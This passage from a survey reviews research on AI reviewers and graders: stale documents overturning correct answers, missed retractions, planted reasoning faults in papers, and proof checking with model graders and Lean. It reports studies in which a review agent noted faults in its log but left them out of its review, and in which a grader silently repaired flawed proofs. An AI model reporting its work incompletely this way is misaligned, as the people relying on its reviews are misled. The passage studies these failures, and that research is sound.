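The judges that Lee and colleagues tested often overruled a supplied reference when it contradicted their memory. Here the judges followed the supplied record, even when other evidence in the same prompt contradicted it. A lack of relevant knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. In the pilot, Gemini identified 11 of 24 replacements when given only the citation, but it detected none of the 12 deleted-link faults when the supplied record read "in force".

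Outdated documents can also override a model's correct memory. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They measured how often a model that answered correctly on its own no longer did so when given an outdated document. For four open models, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% depending on the model and field.

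In those runs, though, the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, so following it was arguably correct. The fairer test left out that instruction and gave the document a neutral heading with its year. On medical questions, the document then overturned 37% of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30% from Llama-3.1-8B, about half the rates with the instruction. Those are small, older models, but in a separate stress test of the newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

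Ahmed and colleagues next showed larger models the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the document stopped applying and once with it dated after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the newer answer in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The researchers conclude that models don't reliably work out from dates whether evidence still applies. But the prompts with only dates didn't state when the document stopped applying, so a model could know that only from training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models use a stated end date than that they reason badly about dates.

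Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found a similar effect of labels. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. Gracia points out that these labels nearly gave away the answer.

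Together, the experiments suggest that a model will usually accept an explicit statement about a document's status unless it contradicts something the model remembers well. Shah's judges could often infer from two abstracts that one document had replaced the other, but they mostly stopped doing so when a status line seemed to settle the matter. This tendency would also explain why small changes in presentation had such large effects, but it is a conjecture, because no single experiment has varied the strength of the memory, the plausibility of the source and the label together. Trusting the status line was reasonable in one respect, because it looked like the result of an official lookup and nothing suggested that the lookup had gaps.

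Ranking newer documents first offers only modest protection against outdated ones. When Ahmed and colleagues did this for sets of one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top.

### Retracted papers

Models that rely on memory rarely identify retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn after publication. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted,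 compared with 16% for Gemma 3 27B and 12% for DeepSeek R1.

The models almost never made the opposite error, wrongly claiming a retraction in about one of 1,700 answers when given the titles and abstracts of sound papers. But their explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right, and for sound papers they sometimes invented a detailed retraction notice. When they answered that a retracted paper had not been retracted, it was often because the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, though an abstract written before the retraction couldn't have mentioned it.

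An evaluator may not mention retractions unless it is asked about them. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or had attracted other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

The same article describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. The test used a reference list that included retracted and sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions, and papers by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so they may have been judging partly by the author's reputation.

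Web access helps only if the tool uses it to check whether a source is still current. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not do so for any paper. These were free versions tested more than a year ago, so current products may do better.

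The failures from memory probably come from the training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of them, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained on it would usually learn a retracted paper's findings without learning that the journal had withdrawn them.

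A database lookup is much more reliable for retractions that are already on record. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up there. His sample came from the Retraction Watch database, however, so it couldn't include retractions that Retraction Watch had missed. That database is updated every working day, but its coverage of corrections and formal expressions of concern is less complete, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page. (Crossref registers permanent identifiers for papers and now publishes the database.)

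Databases also disagree about which papers have been retracted. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 items that at least one of them listed as retracted in April 2023, more than a fifth had conflicting statuses. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch data later that year, so the share may have fallen since.

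Even a complete retraction database would miss some unsound computing papers, because not all of them are retracted. *Predicting retracted research* notes that many conferences have no process for retracting papers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in the field, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). A conference paper with no retraction on record may therefore contain a known error that nobody has formally acted on.

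When the lookup finds a retraction, the evaluator still has to read the citation in context, because an argument may legitimately cite a retracted paper to discuss the retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalizes retracted papers only when they support a claim without a warning.

### How much a silent record proves

Suppose a record lists a share *c* of the documents that have been replaced and never lists a valid document by mistake. A replaced document is missing from the record with probability 1 − *c*, while a valid document is always missing. Finding no entry therefore changes the odds that a document has been replaced as follows:

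$$\text{odds after lookup} = \text{odds before lookup} \times (1-c).$$

If 10% of the cited documents have been replaced and the record lists half of those replacements, a document with no entry has about a 5% chance of having been replaced. If the record lists 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. For a replacement made since the record's last update, *c* is 0 and the lookup provides no evidence.

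An entry in the record is much stronger evidence. It proves that a document has been replaced if the record never lists valid documents. An index kept by the publisher comes close to meeting that condition, but a record compiled by software falls further short. In a separate case study of Indian solar regulation, Shah and colleagues had an AI pipeline extract 186 replacement and amendment links. Two of them checked 34 links and found that 5 recorded no change.

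A reliable record can prove that a document has been replaced, but a document may no longer be current even if the record lists no replacement. In that case, a pipeline should report "no replacement recorded as of [date of the record's last update]", never "in force".

The experiment on RFCs also suggests withholding that result from the evaluator. The pipeline could flag listed replacements by lookup and, for every other document, give the evaluator the texts without a status line. Combining the lookup's 24 catches with each judge's catches from the texts gives 47 of 48 for Gemini, 47 for GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma, compared with 25, 33, 33 and 23 when the judges saw the incomplete record for every document. However, 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys are flagged again.

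Opening the newer document should easily settle many of those false alarms, because RFCs normally state whether they replace an earlier RFC or only update it. In the pilot, when the judges could read the newer document's notice of replacement, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught all 24 faults and flagged none of the date controls.

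## Misread reasoning in empirical papers

An evaluator misreads an argument when the text contains enough to judge a step, but the review still treats a faulty step as sound or a sound step as faulty. A review of the Tessel-300 memo could go wrong in four ways:

- The review misreports what the text claims. The memo would keep human readers on graduate-level proofs, but the review objects that it wants to remove them from every proof.
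- The review misses that a conclusion doesn't follow. It accepts that a second pass removes about 30% of errors because the teams that ran one ended with 30% fewer.
- The evaluator notices a fault but leaves it out. Its working notes record that the teams chose for themselves whether to run a second pass, but the finished review only asks for a clearer description of the procedure.
- The review reports the fault without changing the verdict. It points out that more careful teams may have chosen the second pass, then recommends adopting the memo's proposal on the strength of the 30%.

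Readers need the evaluator's working notes to tell whether it missed a fault or noticed it and left it out of the review. The finished review is enough to show when the verdict doesn't match the comments. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers and still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

### How the parts of a paper support one another

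Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, describe an empirical paper as four linked parts. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the contributions the paper claims. A finding is sound only if every conclusion behind it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. A conclusion depends on its results in the same way. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

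The memo's paragraph about the 24 teams has all four parts.

| Part | In the memo | Does it have the support it needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Follow 24 teams that chose whether to run a second pass | Depends on good practice in the field |
| Result | The eleven teams that ran one ended with 30% fewer errors per proof | Yes, if the counts are right |
| Conclusion | The second pass removes about 30% of errors | No, because the two groups may have differed from the start |
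| Finding | Any team that adopts it can expect the same gain | No, because other teams may differ from these |

Judging a paper's method requires knowledge of the field, but checking whether its results support a conclusion, or its conclusions support a finding, mostly requires only the paper. A tester can therefore alter a paper so that one of these inferences fails, and examine an evaluator's reading and reasoning with little interference from gaps in its knowledge.

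### Broken links in 133 papers

Dycke and Gurevych did this with 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences held between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini map the parts of each paper and then write 391 altered versions, each with a link broken in one of three ways:

- It distorted a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. One paper's claim to outperform text-only baselines and earlier speech models became a claim to outperform all existing models.
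- It added something unmeasured to a conclusion. A 5% gain in accuracy on a mathematics benchmark acquired a further gain of 7% that no experiment had produced.
- It changed a result and left the conclusion alone. In one table, ChatGPT's consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

Another 540 versions served as controls. They kept the reasoning and changed only the surface, by switching between active and passive sentences or between American and British spelling, introducing small language errors, or altering the layout.

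The researchers compared each system's review of an altered version with its review of the original. They counted the comments about soundness, measured the share of positive statements, and recorded the overall score. A competent reviewer should have become more critical after a broken link and hardly changed its review after a surface edit.

None of the reviewers responded significantly more to broken logic than to surface edits on any of the three measures. To check that the measures could detect a response, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment describing the planted fault, and lowered the score. Its response was significant on all three measures. They also expressed each reviewer's extra response to broken logic as a multiple of the normal variation in its reviews. This multiple was 1.70 for the artificial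 reviewer and 0.08 for GPT-4.1. The highest among the real systems was 0.13, for Reviewer2, which is built on Llama 2.

This result is now dated. The reviewers that worked from a plain prompt used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models, all from 2024 or early 2025. The three purpose-built systems (TreeReview, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer) ran on models at least as old.

Even for those systems, the experiment has weaknesses. A language model wrote the faults, so some may not be real. Three language-processing researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this question was only slightly better than chance (0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In a similar check for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers judged 33 of 40 planted errors valid. A minority of invalid faults would weaken the measured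 response but couldn't eliminate it.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, though there is some evidence that overclaiming, at least, is common in real papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a review benchmark with 717 known issues in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. Most of the issues come from corrections in later versions, and 224 of the 717 are statements that claim more than the paper shows.

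A more serious problem is that many of the edits are small. A consistency score of 0.807 may still justify calling a model consistent, and a careful human reviewer might not lower a paper's rating over one inflated sentence. The experiment had no human reviewers for comparison. Natural faults can also run through several sections and be easier to see, so Dycke and Gurevych overstate their case when they argue that a system that does not react to the inserted faults will also fail on real papers.

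The measures are averages and don't record whether a review named the planted fault. The researchers chose them because a review weighs many concerns and can't mention everything. But if a reviewer caught only one fault in five and responded to each as strongly as the artificial reviewer did, its average response would be a fifth as large, and normal variation could hide it. Reviews varied considerably even when a paper changed only on the surface. The old and new reviews from GPT-4o-mini with a generic prompt shared 57% of their combined points, and those from DeepReviewer shared 27%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these systems didn't respond reliably to broken logic, but weaker evidence that they never noticed it.

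### Faults noted in a log but missing from the review

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested whether a review names the same faults. ProReviewer is a review agent that reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of open questions, notes and the paper's claims, each marked as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. The researchers built the agent by training Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

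They tested it on 115 papers from the earlier dataset, with one version for each of the three kinds of fault. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether any weakness listed in the review identified the planted fault. The table shows the detection rates for ProReviewer, three prompted systems on a model about 50 times larger, and another system trained on Qwen3-8B.

| System | Model | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
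|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |

ReviewRL is the most informative comparison because Fang and colleagues gave it the same base model, training stages and rewards as ProReviewer. The 10-point difference probably comes from the log and the step-by-step reading. ProReviewer beats the larger model mostly on distorted findings, and it only ties with AI-Scientist-v2 on conclusions.

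All these rates may be slightly too high. In a hand-checked sample of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections that GPT-5.4 nano credited were real. It sometimes counted a generic remark, such as a request to discuss generalizability, as identifying a specific overclaim. Fang and colleagues also don't report how often the systems raised the same objections to the unaltered papers, so the test has no matched control.

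To find out why ProReviewer missed so many faults, the researchers read its logs and reviews for 150 misses, 50 of each kind. In about half of the misses involving altered results, the agent hadn't checked a changed number against the relevant table or figure. In one case, it logged a claimed improvement as supported even though the altered table no longer showed one. Among the distorted findings, reversals of cause and effect were the hardest to catch. Either direction can sound plausible, so the agent has to work out what the experiment varied and what it measured.

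Faulty conclusions were different. In 44% of the sampled misses, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review didn't mention it. One log marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, but the review mentioned only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). If the sample is representative, ProReviewer's notes contained about 59% of the faulty conclusions, while its reviews reported 27%. The AAAI-26 system also lost some faults between an intermediate stage and the final review. Better selection of what goes into the review could recover some of these faults, though Fang and colleagues don't say how many sound claims the log also marked as weak.

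The logs also contain misreporting. Two experts checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews against the log entries they cited, and those entries against the papers. The entries supported 98.3% of the points, but 12.8% of the entries misrepresented the paper. In one, the agent took 0.5251 from the row for a 90% setting and attributed it to a 70% setting. In another, it correctly recorded that removing 90% of a model's parameters saved only 38% of the computation, but added an explanation that the paper doesn't give and attributed it to the authors.

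### Frontier models in 2026

More recent models find many more planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the cutoffs of the models they tested. Each altered copy contained at most one error in each of four categories: citations, mathematics, numbers and general content. The general errors included typos, mismatches between methods and results, references to evidence missing from the paper, and abstracts that contradicted the body.

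The table gives the detection rates for general and numerical errors. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt contained 978 lines of reviewing instructions. None of the models in the table could run code.

| Model | Prompt | General, astrophysics | General, machine learning | Numbers, astrophysics | Numbers, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
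| GPT-5.5 | short | 66.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | detailed | 72.7% | 84.4% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 48.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | detailed | 58.1% | 68.9% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | short | 26.7% | 28.9% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | detailed | 35.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Each rate is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The differences between models are much larger, and so is the effect of the prompt on Gemini. A statement that "AI reviewers" catch a given share of errors is therefore almost meaningless unless it specifies the model and the instructions.

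These rates can't be compared directly with ProReviewer's 27%, because the papers, faults and scoring all differ. Many of the general errors are contradictions that a reader can spot by comparing two passages. The benchmark leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments, so it provides little evidence about the memo's mistake, which is a bad inference from numbers that all agree.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests for something closer to that kind of mistake. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawn from a list of error types that included causal inference, statistics and generalizability. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Together, the eleven systems he tested caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining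 different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system flagged this possibility. An evaluator can find a contradiction by comparing statements in the paper, but detecting an omission requires knowledge of what the paper should include.

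The 71% also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The systems found the errors in his first set too easily, so he replaced them with subtler ones. A language model matched the reviews to the planted errors, and he spot-checked only a few of its decisions.

He didn't measure false alarms, which is a real gap given how many comments the models made. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, while Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. Some of the other comments may identify real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked. *K2-Horizon* warns of the same problem in its own benchmark, which doesn't penalize extra reports. This gives GPT-6 Astra an advantage, because it reports about 15 issues per paper and the other models report 2 to 7.

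Zubeldia and colleagues examined objections to unaltered copies. Across the frontier systems, a panel of three models judged about 3% of the general objections clearly false. This figure is a share of objections rather than of sound passages, so it isn't the false-positive rate defined earlier. It also covers only objections that GPT-4.1 had classed as definite, so vague or debatable complaints don't count against a reviewer.

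### Real errors that authors had missed

Benchmarks built from real errors don't need to show that planted errors are realistic. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their authors acknowledged or a retraction notice described. Its answer key is reliable about the errors it lists but may omit others, so a correct objection can count as a false alarm. A model can also name the right theorem but give an irrelevant reason for objecting to it.

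In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on SPOT. They selected 26 mathematics and computer-science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs the same model on separate segments of a paper and combines the reports, found 26 (89.7%). The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but that study's grader required a much closer match to the answer key, so only part of the improvement comes from better models.

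The test has two other limitations. The errors were already public, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training, and the tool's Google search step could have found a retraction notice. Every paper was known to be faulty, and Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the tool raised.

The first problem does not arise with unpublished papers. The same researchers offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). That version used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a later survey, 11.6% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents said it had found significant theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix. One author reported a bug that the team had overlooked for months and had to change and add seven or eight pages to fix.

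These are good examples of AI reviewers finding real errors that people had missed, because an author who spends hours repairing a proof has strong reason to check that it was broken. They don't show how often this happens, since authors with a striking experience may have been more likely to answer. No one independently verified the errors, and it is unknown whether human reviewers would have caught them later.

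In the same survey, only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors often reported that the tool had marked a correct argument as wrong because it had reasoned badly or misunderstood the text. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed two other common complaints, about outdated knowledge and badly parsed PDFs, but are still working on this problem.

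### Tying the review to the text

No single check catches all four failures. A claim-to-evidence map is the most useful place to start, because it covers both the missed inference and the fault that disappears between notes and review. An evaluator can build one in five steps:

1. List the paper's main findings in its own words.
2. Under each finding, list the conclusions it needs, and under each conclusion the results it needs, with their locations in the paper.
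3. For each link, ask whether the supporting statements would be enough if they were all true. Mark the link as supported, weak or broken.
4. Put every weak or broken link in the review, or record a reason for leaving it out.
5. Set the verdict from the map. If a main finding depends on a broken link, the verdict can't treat that finding as established.

The table for the 24 teams is a small map of this kind. Because it shows a broken link between result and conclusion, the evaluator would have to raise the self-selection problem and stop relying on the 30%. Fang and colleagues indirectly support the first three steps, since ProReviewer keeps a log that serves a similar purpose and caught more faults than ReviewRL. The fourth step responds to their failure analysis, but they didn't test it. It would probably add false alarms, because an evaluator would have to report or explain away every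 sound claim it had marked as weak.

Recomputing numbers catches a different set of faults. A program can compare each number in the text with the corresponding table entry, and recalculate percentages and differences from the reported values. Zubeldia and colleagues found that an agent with the tools to do this may not use them. They ran Claude Code, a coding agent, on Claude Opus 4.7, with Python available in every run. With the short prompt it never used Python, and it caught 42.2% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With the detailed prompt it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the papers and caught 91.1%.

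Most of that gain came from the instructions, because Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% with the same detailed prompt and no tools. In machine learning, the tools made no significant difference. Even when running the calculation doesn't change the detection rate, it produces a script that a person can inspect and rerun. The memo gives no error counts for either group of teams, so nobody can recompute its 30%. The evaluator should ask for the counts.

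An evaluator should check its reading of a paper before judging it. It can restate the main claims and the reasons for them in a few sentences and let the author correct the restatement. If the restatement said "The memo proposes removing human readers from all proofs", the author could correct it in one line, and the review would not include objections based on that misreading. This adds a round of correspondence and gives authors a chance to improve their argument after submission, so each correction should point to a passage in the text. If no passage supports the correction, the evaluator's confusion was justified and the paper needs revising. None of the studies here measured how many false objections this check would prevent.

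Each objection in the finished review should also quote the passage it disputes, so that a program can confirm that the words appear in the paper. Citing the evaluator's own notes isn't enough, since ProReviewer's audit found that they were sometimes wrong. The value 0.5251 did appear in the table, but under a different setting, so a quotation from a table has to include the row and column headings.

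When an evaluator objects that something is missing from a paper, it has no passage to quote. It can instead state what it looked for and which sections it searched, so that an author can answer a false complaint about missing experiments by pointing to where they appear. This doesn't help with omissions that the evaluator never looks for, such as the deleted disclosures in Litvak's test. To catch those, the evaluator needs a list of statements that papers in the field should contain, such as those about preregistration, exclusions and the full set of measures, and has to check for each one even when nothing in the text looks wrong.

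## Misread reasoning in proofs and in conceptual arguments

A proof leaves an evaluator less room for judgement than an empirical paper does, because each step either follows from the assumptions, known theorems and earlier steps or doesn't. A single bad step can leave the conclusion unproved. Experts may disagree about how much detail a proof can omit, but they can usually settle whether a given step is true.

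### How a model grades a written proof

For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a typical grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro for problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They prompt the model to study a reference solution and grading guidelines, verify every step of the candidate proof, assess how much real progress it makes, and award 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A proof with a sound core and a minor slip gets 6.

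A grader that follows these instructions badly may, for example, accept a gap in a proof because the final answer is right. One problem asks for all strictly increasing functions *g* that take every real value and satisfy *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. OpenAI's o3 tried straight lines, found *g*(*x*) = 5*x*, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 never ruled out functions that aren't straight lines, so the solution would earn few or no points in a competition.

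An evaluator may also repair a flawed step without reporting the flaw. A strong model can often fill a gap in a proof, and if it does so while reading, it grades its own version of the proof instead of the one submitted.

An evaluator may also reject a valid approach because the reference solution takes another. In one geometry problem, a solution unlike the reference relied on a lemma that left out a necessary condition. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution was complete. The human grader openly made this repair, took off a point and gave the solution 6 out of 7, while the automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model marking students' proofs also sometimes gave lower marks to approaches that differed from the instructor's.

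### A false proof, line by line

Luong and colleagues found that their grader often missed plausible but invalid steps, and give an example from a proof about inequalities. The short proof below is invented but makes the same mistake.

**Claim.** If *x*, *y*, *z* and *t* are positive and 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) ≥ *xyzt*, then *xyzt* ≤ 16.

| Line | Step | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ | Yes. The average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. |
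| 2 | $2(x+y+z+t) \ge 8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ | Yes. This doubles line 1. |
| 3 | $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$ | Yes. The claim assumes it. |
| 4 | $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$ | No. Lines 2 and 3 say that one number is at least as large as two others, which doesn't establish which of those two is larger. |
| 5 | $xyzt \le 16$ | Only if line 4 is true. |

The claim itself is false. If *x* is 100 and the other three numbers are 1, the assumption holds because 206 ≥ 100, but the product is 100.

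A grader could easily miss this by testing a convenient case, such as setting all four numbers to 2, where every line holds. Line 4 is true whenever the four numbers are equal, because line 1 is then an equality. A grader that assumes the numbers are equal without saying so has checked a correct proof of a much narrower claim.

Line 5 follows from line 4, so a grader that checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find one fault in the five lines. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong assertion can make a whole argument unsound while the rest of it remains locally valid. In a long proof, the grader therefore has to trace which later results depend on the wrong line.

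### Model graders against experts

A language-model grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single proof. When Luong and colleagues compared average marks for 14 models, their grader's averages correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, but averages over 30 problems hide many individual mistakes. The researchers also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with expert marks, and asked models to sort each solution into one of four categories without a reference solution. The best model, o3, agreed with the experts on 54.0% of the solutions, where guessing would give about 25%.

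Judging only whether a proof is valid or invalid is easier. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested judges on 292 model-written proofs, and GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 89.3%. The human baseline was 90.4%, but it came from a different selection of proofs, so the comparison is only approximate.

The olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues found less favourable results. They introduced errors into chosen steps of correct solutions so that the solutions would lose particular points under the marking scheme. They measured agreement between marks with a score on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count for more. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.6 too few.

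These results are compatible, because a judge can correctly identify a proof as invalid and still deduct the wrong number of points for the fault. The planted faults were probably also harder to notice because the surrounding text came from a correct solution.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as checkers of individual steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake.

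The weak checkers accepted most of the wrong steps. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about as many correct steps and caught 44% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with accuracies on correct and wrong steps that averaged 86.5%.

Pandit and colleagues also compared asking models directly for the first error in a solution with having them label every step. Labelling raised GPT-5's average from 70.6% to 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 14 points, but some weaker models did worse on a measure that penalizes lopsided performance. More reasoning also helped, but taking a majority vote over many quick judgements from a smaller model did not. That makes sense if the checker has to follow a chain of dependencies, which a hurried reading will miss each time.

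Checking every step can also work for research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. Simpler methods accepted some of the invalid proofs repeatedly and rejected valid ones for pedantic reasons. With only 10 invalid proofs, however, a checker that catches 75% of flaws would still find them all about 6% of the time.

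*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows, with newer models and a larger sample, that extra strictness can have drawbacks. It analyses 137 submissions to a contest with eight research-level questions in number theory. Experts judged 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then judged the same proofs with and without a review pipeline. The pipeline ran the submitted code, summarized the written proof and the code separately, compared the summaries, and gave all of this to the model before its verdict.

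The table combines the three models' verdicts, with counts calculated from the published percentages. A proof counts as flagged by a model if the model rated it anything less than correct.

| | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 220 of 249 (88%) | 229 of 249 (92%) |
| False-positive rate | 46 of 162 (28%) | 58 of 162 (36%) |
| Exact agreement with the expert | 66.2% | 63.3% |

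The pipeline caught nine more faulty proofs but also flagged twelve more correct ones. Catching those nine may be worth twelve extra readings if a person checks every flagged proof, but it is probably not worth rejecting twelve correct proofs if a flag means rejection.

Sonnet 5.5 was the best of the three, agreeing with the experts on 73.7% of the proofs without the pipeline. Sorani and colleagues also collected verdicts from Claude Opus 5 but didn't analyse them, so the strongest current graders may do better. One person judged each part of a submission after reading AI summaries and with help from OpenAI's Codex, so the expert verdicts aren't entirely independent of AI.

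Expert labels are also limited because experts can disagree about whether a proof's logic is correct. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a solution reached the correct final result but only 66.7% of the time on whether it contained incorrect logic. A model that disagrees with one expert about where a proof fails might therefore agree with another.

### What a proof assistant checks

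Formal verification replaces the grader's judgement of each step with a computation. An author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results already proved. Lean would reject line 4 of the false proof no matter how convincing the surrounding text was.

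A Lean file can compile even when parts of the proof are missing. The command "sorry" stands in for an absent proof, and "axiom" adds an assumption without proving it. A program can search for both. In the Ramanujan Challenge, experts judged the Lean code correct in none of the submissions that contained such commands, compared with 58% of the other submissions that used Lean.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose someone formalizes the false claim but uses the same variable for all four numbers. The statement becomes "if *x* is positive and 8*x* ≥ *x*⁴, then *x*⁴ ≤ 16". This is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it covers only the case where all four numbers are equal. The silent repair that misled the grader now occurs in the formal statement, where a successful check makes it look more trustworthy.

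Sorani and colleagues examined four Lean solutions to one of the contest's two open conjectures. One was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and the other two had serious problems and did not formalize the theorem in question.

A reader can check the match without reading the formal proof, because only the statement, the definitions it uses and any added axioms matter. A model can help by translating the formal statement into plain language without seeing the original, so that the reader can compare the translation with the original. A model that has seen the original may repeat what the author meant. A model that sees only the single-variable version should mention one number in its translation instead of four.

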